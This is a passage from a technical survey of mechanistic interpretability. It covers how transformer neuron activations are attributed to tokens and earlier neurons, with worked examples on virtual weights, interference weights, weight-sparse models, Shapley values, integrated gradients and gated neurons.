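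The fractions also depend on the size of the scores. The printed formula uses the tokens' vectors before normalisation, although the neuron reads them after it. If the formula used the normalised vectors, with a normalisation scale of 2, the scores in the GELU example would be 2.6 and 1.4 instead of 1.3 and 0.7, and token 1's fraction would rise from 65% to 77%. It is also unclear how the formula applies to the Llama and Qwen models in the experiments, because it assumes a neuron with one read vector and their gated neurons have two.

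The scores can also depend on how the text is divided. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the model splits "Catalonia" into "Catal" and "onia", which score 6.16 and 1.27 for the output, a total of 7.43. When the whole word is treated as a single component from the start, it scores only 6.38, and the scores of the other words rise. With the ratio or slope rule and the bias kept separate, the word's score would equal the sum of its pieces' scores.

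The softmax still did better than two linear rules in a direct comparison. On a set of factual prompts, Hong and colleagues masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, about one token in these short prompts. The probability of the correct answer in Llama-2-7B fell by 81% with the softmax, by 65% with a rule that subtracts the lowest score before dividing by the total, and by 59% with a rule that shares the activation linearly, much like *DecompX*. The linear rules may have done worse because linear shares become huge when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 10 and −9.9 to a neuron with an output of 0.1 become shares of 100 and −99 times that output. The comparison covers one model and one dataset, and it supports the softmax more as a way to rank tokens than as a measure of how much each one contributed.

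### Results on text

Hong and colleagues also compared DePass with gradient and attention methods on the factual prompts and on sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. In Llama-2-13B, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking the other methods' top-ranked tokens. When they masked all but the top-ranked tokens, the methods performed about equally, with attention-based scores slightly ahead.

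Another of their experiments shows why the difference between source positions and input tokens matters in practice. They put a false statement before a question and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to detect untruthfulness in the stream. An existing method, TACS, masks the words at the positions the probe flags. DePass traces the flagged vectors back to the input tokens that produced them and masks those instead. Both methods masked the same number of tokens in each prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers in percent:

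| Model and test | No statement | False statement | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 83.6 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.2 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |

Across six models and two tests, DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were the two Qwen models on TruthfulQA. The largest gains came on CounterFact, where the false statement gives a specific wrong answer. A few words there probably contain most of the misinformation, which then spreads to later positions. Tracing back to input tokens should help most in such cases.

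The content at a token's position can come mostly from an earlier token. In a text about climate change and urban planning, a feature for climate change in Llama-3.1-8B had an activation of 7.5 at the word "environmental". DePass attributes 9.4 of this to "climate", 21 tokens earlier, −0.7 to "environmental" itself, and the rest to other tokens. If a later head had read the feature from that position, a split by source position would have credited "environmental". Hong and colleagues chose this as one of three cases to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how common such large shifts are.

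### What "lossless" means

Hong and colleagues call their decomposition lossless because the tokens' vectors always add up to the model's actual stream. The vectors would also add up if each neuron's output were divided among the tokens equally or at random, as long as the fractions summed to one. The exact total therefore confirms that the arithmetic is right and nothing is missing, but it is not evidence that any token received the right share.

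Hong and colleagues also note the usual limitation of freezing attention patterns, which is that a word gets no credit for making a head attend to a different word.

A lossless decomposition does not predict what happens when the text changes. The clearest demonstration is in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025). Golden froze the normalisation scales, the attention patterns and the nonlinear part of each neuron in six families of models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama. This made the final vector a sum with one term per input token, where each term is a matrix multiplied by that token's embedding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum matched the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million.

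Golden has to compute new matrices for every text, because they do not accurately reproduce the model's output even for slightly different embeddings. In Llama's gated neurons, Golden also freezes the factor that passes through the nonlinearity and assigns credit only through the second factor. Freezing that second factor instead, and replacing the nonlinearity with a suitable straight line, would reproduce the output just as exactly but could give the tokens different shares of the credit.

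## Contributions from earlier neurons

Dividing a neuron's output among tokens requires a rule for its nonlinearity. Treating the neuron itself as the contributor avoids this problem, because its activation is a single known number by the time a later layer reads it. For a neuron with activation a and write vector v, the contribution to a later neuron at the same position is

contribution = a × (ŵ · v) / s

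where ŵ is the later neuron's folded read vector and s is the normalisation scale. The dot product ŵ · v is the virtual weight between the two neurons. With a virtual weight of 0.8, an activation of 3 and a scale of 2, the contribution is 1.2.

Elhage and colleagues introduced the term "virtual weights" for whole layers. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives a matrix that describes how the later layer reads the earlier one's output, however many layers lie between them. For two MLP layers, each entry of this matrix is the virtual weight between one pair of neurons. GPT-2 Small has about 623 million of these neuron-to-neuron weights, five times its number of parameters. In models with gated neurons, each pair has two virtual weights, because the later neuron has two read vectors.

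GPT-2's activation function, GELU, can output values as low as about −0.17, so an inactive neuron with a positive virtual weight can slightly lower the later neuron's pre-activation.

The formula covers only neurons at the same position. A neuron at position 3 can affect a neuron at position 7 only if attention heads carry its output there. Through a single head, the contribution is

α × a × (ŵ · M v) / (s′ × s)

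Here α is the head's attention weight on position 3, M is its combined value and output matrix (with the gain folded in), and s′ is the scale that divided the stream at position 3 before the head read it. This amount is already part of the head's contribution. Neurons can also affect later ones through neurons in between, and gradient-based methods try to estimate these indirect effects.

### A fixed factor and a changing one

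The virtual weight is fixed, while the activation and the scale depend on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) bases its method on this distinction. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using many more units than the layer has, with only a few active at once. These units, called features, have read and write vectors like neurons, so the same kind of formula applies to them.

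Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why the fixed factor is useful. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it. The weights can help answer such questions. Without running any text, they took the dot product of one first-layer feature's read vector in GPT-2 Small with every token's embedding. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

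But a large virtual weight may never matter. Suppose a GELU neuron T fires only in Python code. An earlier neuron P, active only in French text, has a virtual weight of 4 to T. Another earlier neuron Q, active only in code, has a virtual weight of 0.5 to T. The scale is 2 in both kinds of text.

| | French text | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of P | 3 | 0 |
| Contribution of P | 6 | 0 |
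| Activation of Q | 0 | 6 |
| Contribution of Q | 0 | 1.5 |
| Everything else, including the bias | −9 | 0.5 |
| Pre-activation of T | −3 | 2 |
| Activation of T | about 0 | 1.95 |

P has eight times Q's virtual weight and makes the largest positive contribution in the table. With the scale frozen, removing P's contribution on the French text would lower T's pre-activation from −3 to −9, but T is inactive at both values. Removing Q's contribution on the Python code would cut T's activation from 1.95 to 0.35. Ranking T's inputs by virtual weight would put P first, although P never affects T's output.

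Such weights seem to be common in large models. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that many virtual weights in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. But checking for joint activity works poorly for negative weights. If a virtual weight of −4 from P to T kept T from firing in French text, that weight would be the reason the two neurons were never active together.

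### Why a narrow stream produces unwanted weights

A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small reads from a 768-dimensional residual stream to which 33,792 earlier neurons have written. At most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, so most write vectors must overlap with many unrelated read vectors.

Suppose, for example, that each of three earlier neurons should activate a different one of three later neurons, but the residual stream has only two dimensions. The best arrangement gives both neurons in each intended pair the same direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. If all the vectors have length 1, the three intended virtual weights are 1 and the other six are −0.5.

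When one earlier neuron fires with an activation of 1, its partner gets 1 and the other two later neurons get −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the unintended weights don't change any later neuron's output. When two earlier neurons fire together, each partner gets only 0.5. When all three fire, the contributions cancel and no later neuron fires. The arrangement works only if the neurons are rarely active at the same time.

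Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, so a single neuron with a random write vector contributes negligibly to a later neuron. But if a thousand such neurons fired equally strongly, their combined contribution would typically be about as large as that of one perfectly aligned neuron firing at the same strength.

Researchers call this crowding superposition and call the unwanted connections it creates interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies them in networks whose intended connections are known. The simplest network compresses 100 features, each active about 2% of the time, into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights are intended and the other 9,900 result from the compression.

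Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first defines it as the difference between a weight and its ideal value. The second counts a whole weight as interference if removing it lowers the network's loss or leaves it unchanged. These definitions can disagree. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.7, the first counts the missing 0.3 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as useful if removing it raises the loss.

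They also trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing two networks can therefore help identify interference, although training a large model twice would be expensive.

Ignoring small weights does not always remove interference, because useful and interfering weights can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues built a second network with this overlap, using 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of intended connections. They had to try several designs to get this result, so it shows that overlap is possible but not how common it is. They present all of these findings as preliminary.

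A contribution that comes through an interference weight is still part of the pre-activation, so leaving it out would make the sum wrong. Interference weights cause difficulty when researchers use virtual weights to work out what a neuron is for.

### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a real but very small language model, which they trained on English text and code. It has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so there is no scale to divide the virtual weights by.

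The model has only one MLP layer, so none of its neurons receives input from another. The researchers also replaced the layer's 1,024 neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Their virtual weights form about 331 million connections among tokens, positions, features and output scores. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about pairs of neurons, but interference has the same cause in both cases, a narrow residual stream.

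They measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without the weight, averaged over text. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's output score, they estimate it as

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of (a² × p × (1 − p))

where a is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. A large weight has little effect if its source is rarely active, or if the model considers the token impossible whenever the source is active. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss would rise without the weight. It is negative for a weight that makes predictions worse.

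In the clearest example, the model has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output score is the one to "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model push the score of "utions" back down. Ranked by effectiveness, the top weights from "IN" go to plausible capitalised endings, with "T" first and the correct "E" second.

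A feature's largest weights can be very helpful for understanding it, but they can also be misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the East Asian full stop and fragments of Chinese characters, whereas a feature for French word endings has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script.

Another feature shows how hard it can be to explain a unit from its weights. It fires on line breaks in blocks of code, yet its weight from the line-break token is small. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but the head route supplies nearly opposite amounts, so the two mostly cancel. The useful weights are the strongly negative ones from other kinds of white space. They keep the feature from firing on other white space in code, where attention gives it similar input to what it gets at line breaks.

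Across the whole model, a weight's effectiveness predicted whether it could be removed without much harm far better than its size did. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by about 0.01 from 3.38, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07. Random guessing would give a loss of 8.32. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and in each group of weights the most effective helpful one was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one.

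This still leaves a lot of weights. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. A small minority provided most of the benefit, but the researchers estimate that preserving 90% of it would require 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They conclude that removing interference is not enough to make the weights readable, and that researchers probably need better units than tokens and transcoder features.

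### A map of neuron pairs

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) contains the largest weight-only survey of actual neurons. It covers every pair of components that could be connected in seven models, from GPT-2 Small to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. Mapping GPT-2 Small takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Wang calculates a coupling coefficient between 0 and 1 for each pair. For two neurons, it is the absolute value of the cosine between the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's folded read vector. The virtual weight is the signed cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. The coefficient therefore does not show whether the earlier neuron raises or lowers the later one's pre-activation, and one pair can have a higher coefficient than another but a smaller virtual weight because its vectors are shorter.

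The advantage of using the cosine is that its chance level is known exactly. If one of the two vectors pointed in a random direction, the squared coefficient would average 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. The table compares GPT-2 Small's 623 million neuron pairs with what chance would produce:

| Coupling coefficient above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
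| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2,066 |

Most pairs look random, and the spread of their cosines is within 3% of what chance predicts. But far more pairs are closely aligned than chance can explain. Wang calls pairs with a cosine of 0.5 or above "wires". The 160-million-parameter Pythia has the same number of neuron pairs as GPT-2 Small but only 725 wires, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia has 1,837 among 133 billion pairs.

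Wires are too rare to explain what most neurons respond to. In GPT-2 Small, at least 93% of the 33,792 neurons after the first layer have no incoming wire. Even at the lower threshold of 0.2, neurons average only about four inputs each.

On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wired neurons may be correlated because one drives the other or because both respond to the same thing. Wang did not test whether removing one neuron changes its partner's activation, and describes the map as showing potential connections, not actual traffic.

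Wang tested the connections from neurons to induction heads, which copy repeated text. When Wang set the 1,000 neurons most closely aligned with these heads to their average activations, GPT-2 Small lost 19.5% of its copying ability, compared with 0.1% for random sets of neurons. Doing the same to only the top 100 removed less than 1%, so the neurons identified from the weights mattered only as a large group.

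### How many inputs a neuron needs

Adding activations to the weights gives a better idea of how many inputs a neuron depends on. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* scores each earlier component by how much its contribution varies from text to text:

relevance = (virtual weight)² × variance of (activation / scale)

The paper lists earlier neurons individually and splits each attention layer's output into as many parts as the stream has dimensions. For each target neuron, it keeps the highest-scoring components, sets the rest to their averages and recomputes the pre-activation with the scale frozen. It then measures how well the new value separates cases where the neuron was originally active from cases where it was not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Keeping the top 5% of components gave a score above 0.9 in most layers of four GPT-2 models and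 Qwen2.5-0.5B, while keeping a random 25% gave only about 0.7 to 0.86.

Virtual weights alone were nearly as good as the full score for choosing components in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, though less so in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen. Variance alone did much worse in all five models. So although many large virtual weights may be interference, the weights still contain most of the information about which inputs matter to a particular neuron.

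The 5% is a smaller share than one might expect in a dense network, but for a neuron in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small it still comes to about 1,200 components. Fewer may be enough, since the paper did not search for the smallest sufficient set. The closely aligned neurons in Wang's map could make up only a tiny part of these components, so the rest must be attention outputs and neurons with weaker alignment. Many of the neurons included are also inactive on any one text. Setting all but the most active 5% of neurons in each earlier layer to a typical inactive value hardly changed the results.

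The two studies also show why alignment and contribution can differ. In Wang's map, the last-layer neurons of GPT-2 Small align much more closely with the token embeddings than the first-layer neurons do. Yet *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* finds that embeddings dominate the input of first-layer neurons, whose pre-activations change little even when 99% of the other components are set to their averages. The stream contains little besides the embeddings at the first MLP layer, but thousands of other components have added to it by the last layer.

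### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose neurons have few inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

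Each neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few of the stream's coordinates. The choice of coordinates matters, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero. The virtual weight between two neurons is exactly zero unless the later one reads a coordinate that the earlier one writes to. If each neuron wrote to four of 2,000 coordinates and read from four, chosen at random, fewer than 1% of pairs would have a nonzero virtual weight. The sum for a pre-activation would then have few terms, and much less interference would be possible.

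Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple coding tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

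Other circuits are more complicated. The one that counts nested brackets uses components with 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified explanation have another 1,217. The explanation still led to correct predictions. In it, an attention head averages over the text to estimate how deeply a list is nested, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, closing them with one bracket instead of two.

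*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on English text and also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the search can find circuits that do not reflect how the full model works. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, with about 30 units compared with about 10 for a similar task that made sense. Some units also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

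Normalisation is part of the reason, because removing most of the model shrinks the scale, which amplifies the few contributions that remain. When Drori froze the scale, the circuits became much larger. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. Splitting a pre-activation doesn't require this search, because one can list the neuron's few inputs in the intact model.

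The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that can compete with the most capable ones.

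Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small networks that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In a four-layer sparse model, they changed the value that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe both results as preliminary.

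## From pre-activation to activation: thresholds and gates

Later layers receive a neuron's activation, not its pre-activation, so tracing influence through a neuron means accounting for its nonlinearity. The contributions sum exactly to the pre-activation, but the nonlinearity usually breaks this additivity.

### A neuron that needs two inputs

Take a neuron with a bias of −1 and two inputs, A and B, which each contribute 1 when they are present:

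activation = ReLU(A + B − 1)

With both inputs present, the pre-activation and the activation are both 1. With only one, the pre-activation is 0 and the neuron stays silent, so it computes a logical AND. There are several reasonable ways to work out how much of the activation came from each input (with the normalisation scale frozen), and they disagree:

| Method | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
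| Remove one input, keep the other | 1 | 1 | How far would the activation fall without this input? |
| Add one input on its own | 0 | 0 | How much activation does this input produce alone? |
| Shapley value, from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does this input add, averaged over the orders in which the inputs could arrive? |
| Integrated gradients, from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the activation is due to this input if both grow from zero together? |
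| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | How fast would the activation change if this input grew by a small percentage? |

The removal effects add up to 2, although the activation is 1, because each removal reduces it to 0. The gradient scores also add up to 2, and adding the bias of −1 gives the activation. Oh and Schuler's slope rule for tokens works this way.

Removal and gradient times input give the same numbers here only because removing one input takes the neuron exactly to its threshold. If A and B contributed 0.8 each, the activation would be 0.6. Removing either would lower it by 0.6, while gradient times input would still give 0.8. In general, removing a contribution c from an active ReLU neuron lowers the activation by c or by the whole activation, whichever is smaller. Contributions therefore predict changes in activation well when the neuron is far above its threshold, but poorly when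 it is close. For this reason, it helps to report the pre-activation alongside the contributions.

### Shapley values and integrated gradients

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide what a group of players earns together. For a neuron, an input's Shapley value is how much the activation rises when that input is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. In the AND neuron, adding the first input leaves the activation unchanged and adding the second raises it by 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

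Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the shares for each. Calculating the shares exactly requires the output for every subset of inputs, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so researchers sample random orders instead. Sampling takes little compute for a single neuron with a frozen scale, because each step only requires adding a contribution and applying the nonlinearity again.

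*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. This method moves all the inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient for each input along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the input moved. In the AND neuron, the pre-activation rises from −1 to 1 along this path, so the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, and each input gets 0.5.

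For an ungated neuron, the integral has a simple answer. If input k contributes cₖ, the nonlinearity is g and the baseline sets every contribution to zero, then

share of k = cₖ × (g(z) − g(b̂)) / (z − b̂)

Integrated gradients multiplies every contribution by the same number, so it normally keeps their order, or reverses it if the number is negative. *DecompX* uses a similar ratio but measures it from zero instead of from the bias. Shapley values can change the proportions between contributions. With contributions of 3 and 1 and a bias of −1, the activation is 3. Integrated gradients divides it into 2.25 and 0.75, while the Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5, because only the larger input can make the neuron fire by itself.

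The two methods differ more when one input keeps the neuron off. Suppose the bias is 0, A contributes 1 and B contributes −3. The activation is 0, but it would be 1 without B. The Shapley values are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Integrated gradients gives both inputs 0, because the pre-activation is below the threshold along the whole path. The methods disagree in a similar way over the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and say that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

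Changing the baseline can matter as much as changing the method. Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 0.5. From (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Similarly, B gets all the credit in the AND neuron if the comparison text already contains A. Suppose A is the first name "Michael" and B is the surname "Jordan". Each gets half the credit for "Michael Jordan" when the comparison text contains neither name, but "Jordan" gets all of it when the comparison text is "Michael Smith".

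Neither method is a reliable guide to what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large class of methods that includes both. In this class, the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and an input that doesn't interact with the others is treated on its own. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who knows only these shares cannot in general do better than guessing whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. An input with a share of zero can also still affect the output. Integrated gradients gives zero to input B above, yet B is the only thing stopping the neuron from firing.

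Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs instead. This is very easy for one neuron, since its bias and nonlinearity are known. A researcher can find the direct effect of removing a component by subtracting its contribution from the pre-activation and reapplying the nonlinearity. Shapley values and integrated gradients are useful when the shares have to add up to the activation, for example to pass credit back to an earlier layer.

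### First and last names in Pythia

Language models need something like the AND neuron to recall facts about people. A model should know that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball without concluding the same about someone named Michael Duncan. *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, studied how the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model does this for about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

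The team first reduced the problem to five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6. The input to these layers is the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and their output indicates the athlete's sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. Because the input is a plain sum, anything specific to the combination of names has to come from a nonlinear step.

The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons each compute an AND directly from the first name and surname. A neuron that fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would in practice compute "Michael or Tim" AND "Jordan or Duncan", so it would also fire for Tim Jordan. These false positives would do little harm if each athlete activated a different set of neurons, because all the neurons in a set would support the correct sport and their errors would mostly cancel.

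To test this, the team needed a way to tell whether a neuron computes an AND itself or only receives one that earlier neurons have computed. They used a measure called non-linear excess, which compares the full name with names that share one part or neither. For the AND neuron above, it works like this:

| Name | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 |
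| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | −1 | 0 |
| Excess (first − second − third + fourth) | 0 | 1 |

The excess is zero for a quantity that adds up evidence from the two names, positive for an AND, and negative for an OR. Here the excess first appears in the activation, so this neuron computes the AND. If the pre-activation already had the excess, the neuron would be passing on an earlier result.

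The team measured how much excess each neuron's GELU added, averaging over roughly 100 first names and 100 surnames. They weighted each neuron's addition by how strongly its output affects an attention head in layer 16 that extracts the sport. If the hypothesis were right, these additions would account for nearly all the excess that reaches the head, but the median share was about 23%. The rest must come mainly from neurons that build on ANDs computed in earlier layers.

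This measure required many subjective choices, such as ignoring negative excess in the pre-activation, and the team warned against relying on it too heavily. Two simpler tests also counted against the hypothesis. Replacing the connections between pairs of MLP layers with their averages clearly damaged the model's recall, especially for connections from layer 2, which should not happen if every neuron works directly from the names. The damage from layer 2 might have another explanation, which is that the layer makes a fixed change to the name vectors and later layers depend on it. The team also disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his college, team and shirt number. If the neurons only recognised his name, the same ones should have mattered for every fact. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two facts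 whose answers were both years.

The team also considered a two-stage process in which early layers turn each full name into a distinctive vector and later layers look up the sport. They tested whether the MLP outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" had the same midpoint as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", as they would if the layers were linear. Most layers' outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to losing this structure completely. But a simple classifier could already recover some information about the sport from the early layers, so the two stages are not cleanly separate. The team rejected the strict version of this hypothesis, thought a looser version might be partly true, and said they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the mechanism.

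One neuron did have a fairly clear role. It responds more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Setting it to its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Its read vector partly matches the direction it writes to, so it amplifies baseball information already present. With the matching directions removed from its read vector, it still responded more strongly to the baseball player 83% of the time, so it does more than amplify. Decomposing its pre-activation could show which earlier neurons supply the information, but not where the ANDs happened, since that depends on those neurons' nonlinearities.

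A simpler case provides better evidence of an AND. Quirke and Heindrich (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, describe late-layer neurons that continue common German letter sequences, but only when an earlier neuron that detects German text is active. During training, the German detector and the sequence neurons first developed separately, each with its own use, and the model gradually combined them later.

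### Below the threshold

*Fact Finding* treats GELU as a soft version of ReLU, which works well for large activations. But GELU dips below zero, as does the similar SiLU function that Llama uses, so a positive contribution can lower the activation. For example, a contribution of 1.25 that raises a GELU neuron's pre-activation from −2 to −0.75 lowers its activation from about −0.05 to about −0.17.

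Such small values can matter. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) studies a small class of neurons that are unusually important for telling similar inputs apart. Removing them makes the whole model collapse. When the activation function is smooth, as GELU is, these neurons distinguish the inputs with negative pre-activations, especially in early layers. Treating every negative pre-activation as "off" would miss this.

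### Two sums and a product

Gated neurons have two weighted sums in place of a single pre-activation. If G is the sum that goes into the gate and U is the other sum, then in Llama

activation = SiLU(G) × U

SiLU(G) is G × σ(G), where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The sums still split exactly by component, but a component's effect on their product depends on what the others contribute.

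Suppose component A contributes 2 to the gate only, and component B contributes 3 to the other sum only. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Removing either component reduces it to 0.

The half rule is a common way to divide this activation. It freezes the sigmoid at its actual value, which leaves a plain product of two sums, and then gives half the credit to each sum. If component k contributes Gₖ to the gate and Uₖ to the other sum,

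share of k = ½ × σ(G) × (Gₖ × U + G × Uₖ)

The contributions Gₖ add up to G and the contributions Uₖ add up to U, so the shares add up to ½ × σ(G) × 2GU, which is the activation. In the example, A and B each get 2.64.

Arora and colleagues, who used the rule to find their small circuits of Llama neurons, prove that the shares add up. They also show that without the factor of one half, credit would double each time it passed back through a gated layer. This is because doubling both sums quadruples their product, and for any function that grows in this way, gradient times input gives exactly twice the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues include the half rule in RelP for the same reason, and *MambaLRP* (2024) applies it to the gates in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer.

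The equal division may look arbitrary, but it agrees with both methods from the AND example. Multiplying out G × U gives one term for every pair of contributions. The half rule gives a component the whole term when it supplied both factors and half the term when another component supplied one of them. With the sigmoid frozen, Shapley values and integrated gradients from zero give exactly the same shares. Without the freeze, they can differ:

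| Method | A (gate) | B (other sum) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| Half rule | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Shapley value, nothing frozen | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Integrated gradients, nothing frozen | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
| All credit to the other sum | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

The last row applies the "signal-take-all" rule from *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), which treats one factor of a product as a gate and gives it no credit. In attention, this means treating the attention weights as fixed. Golden's linear maps do much the same with Llama's gated neurons. The rule makes sense if the gate is open on all the texts being compared and only the other sum varies. If the gate varies instead, the rule gives no credit to the component responsible for that variation.

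The half rule can badly understate the influence of a component that closes the gate. If a third component, D, contributes −4 to the gate in the example, the gate sum falls from 2 to −2 and the activation from 5.28 to −0.72. The half rule gives D a share of −0.72, but removing D would raise the activation by 6.0, about eight times as much. The discrepancy arises because the rule freezes the sigmoid at 0.12, its value with the gate closed, while removing D would raise it to 0.88.

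The freeze would be unnecessary if the gate had no nonlinearity. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* studies such networks, where the activation is G × U, and reports that they perform competitively. Their weights alone determine how every pair of input directions interacts, so researchers can analyse a layer without running any text. The half rule divides the product exactly in these networks, though the effect of removing a component still differs from its share.

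### How the two read vectors relate

Whether the same components contribute to both sums depends partly on the angle between the two read vectors. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared these vectors in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and found them nearly orthogonal in the vast majority of neurons. The gate therefore usually reads a different direction from the other sum, so the contributions to one sum are a poor guide to the contributions to the other.

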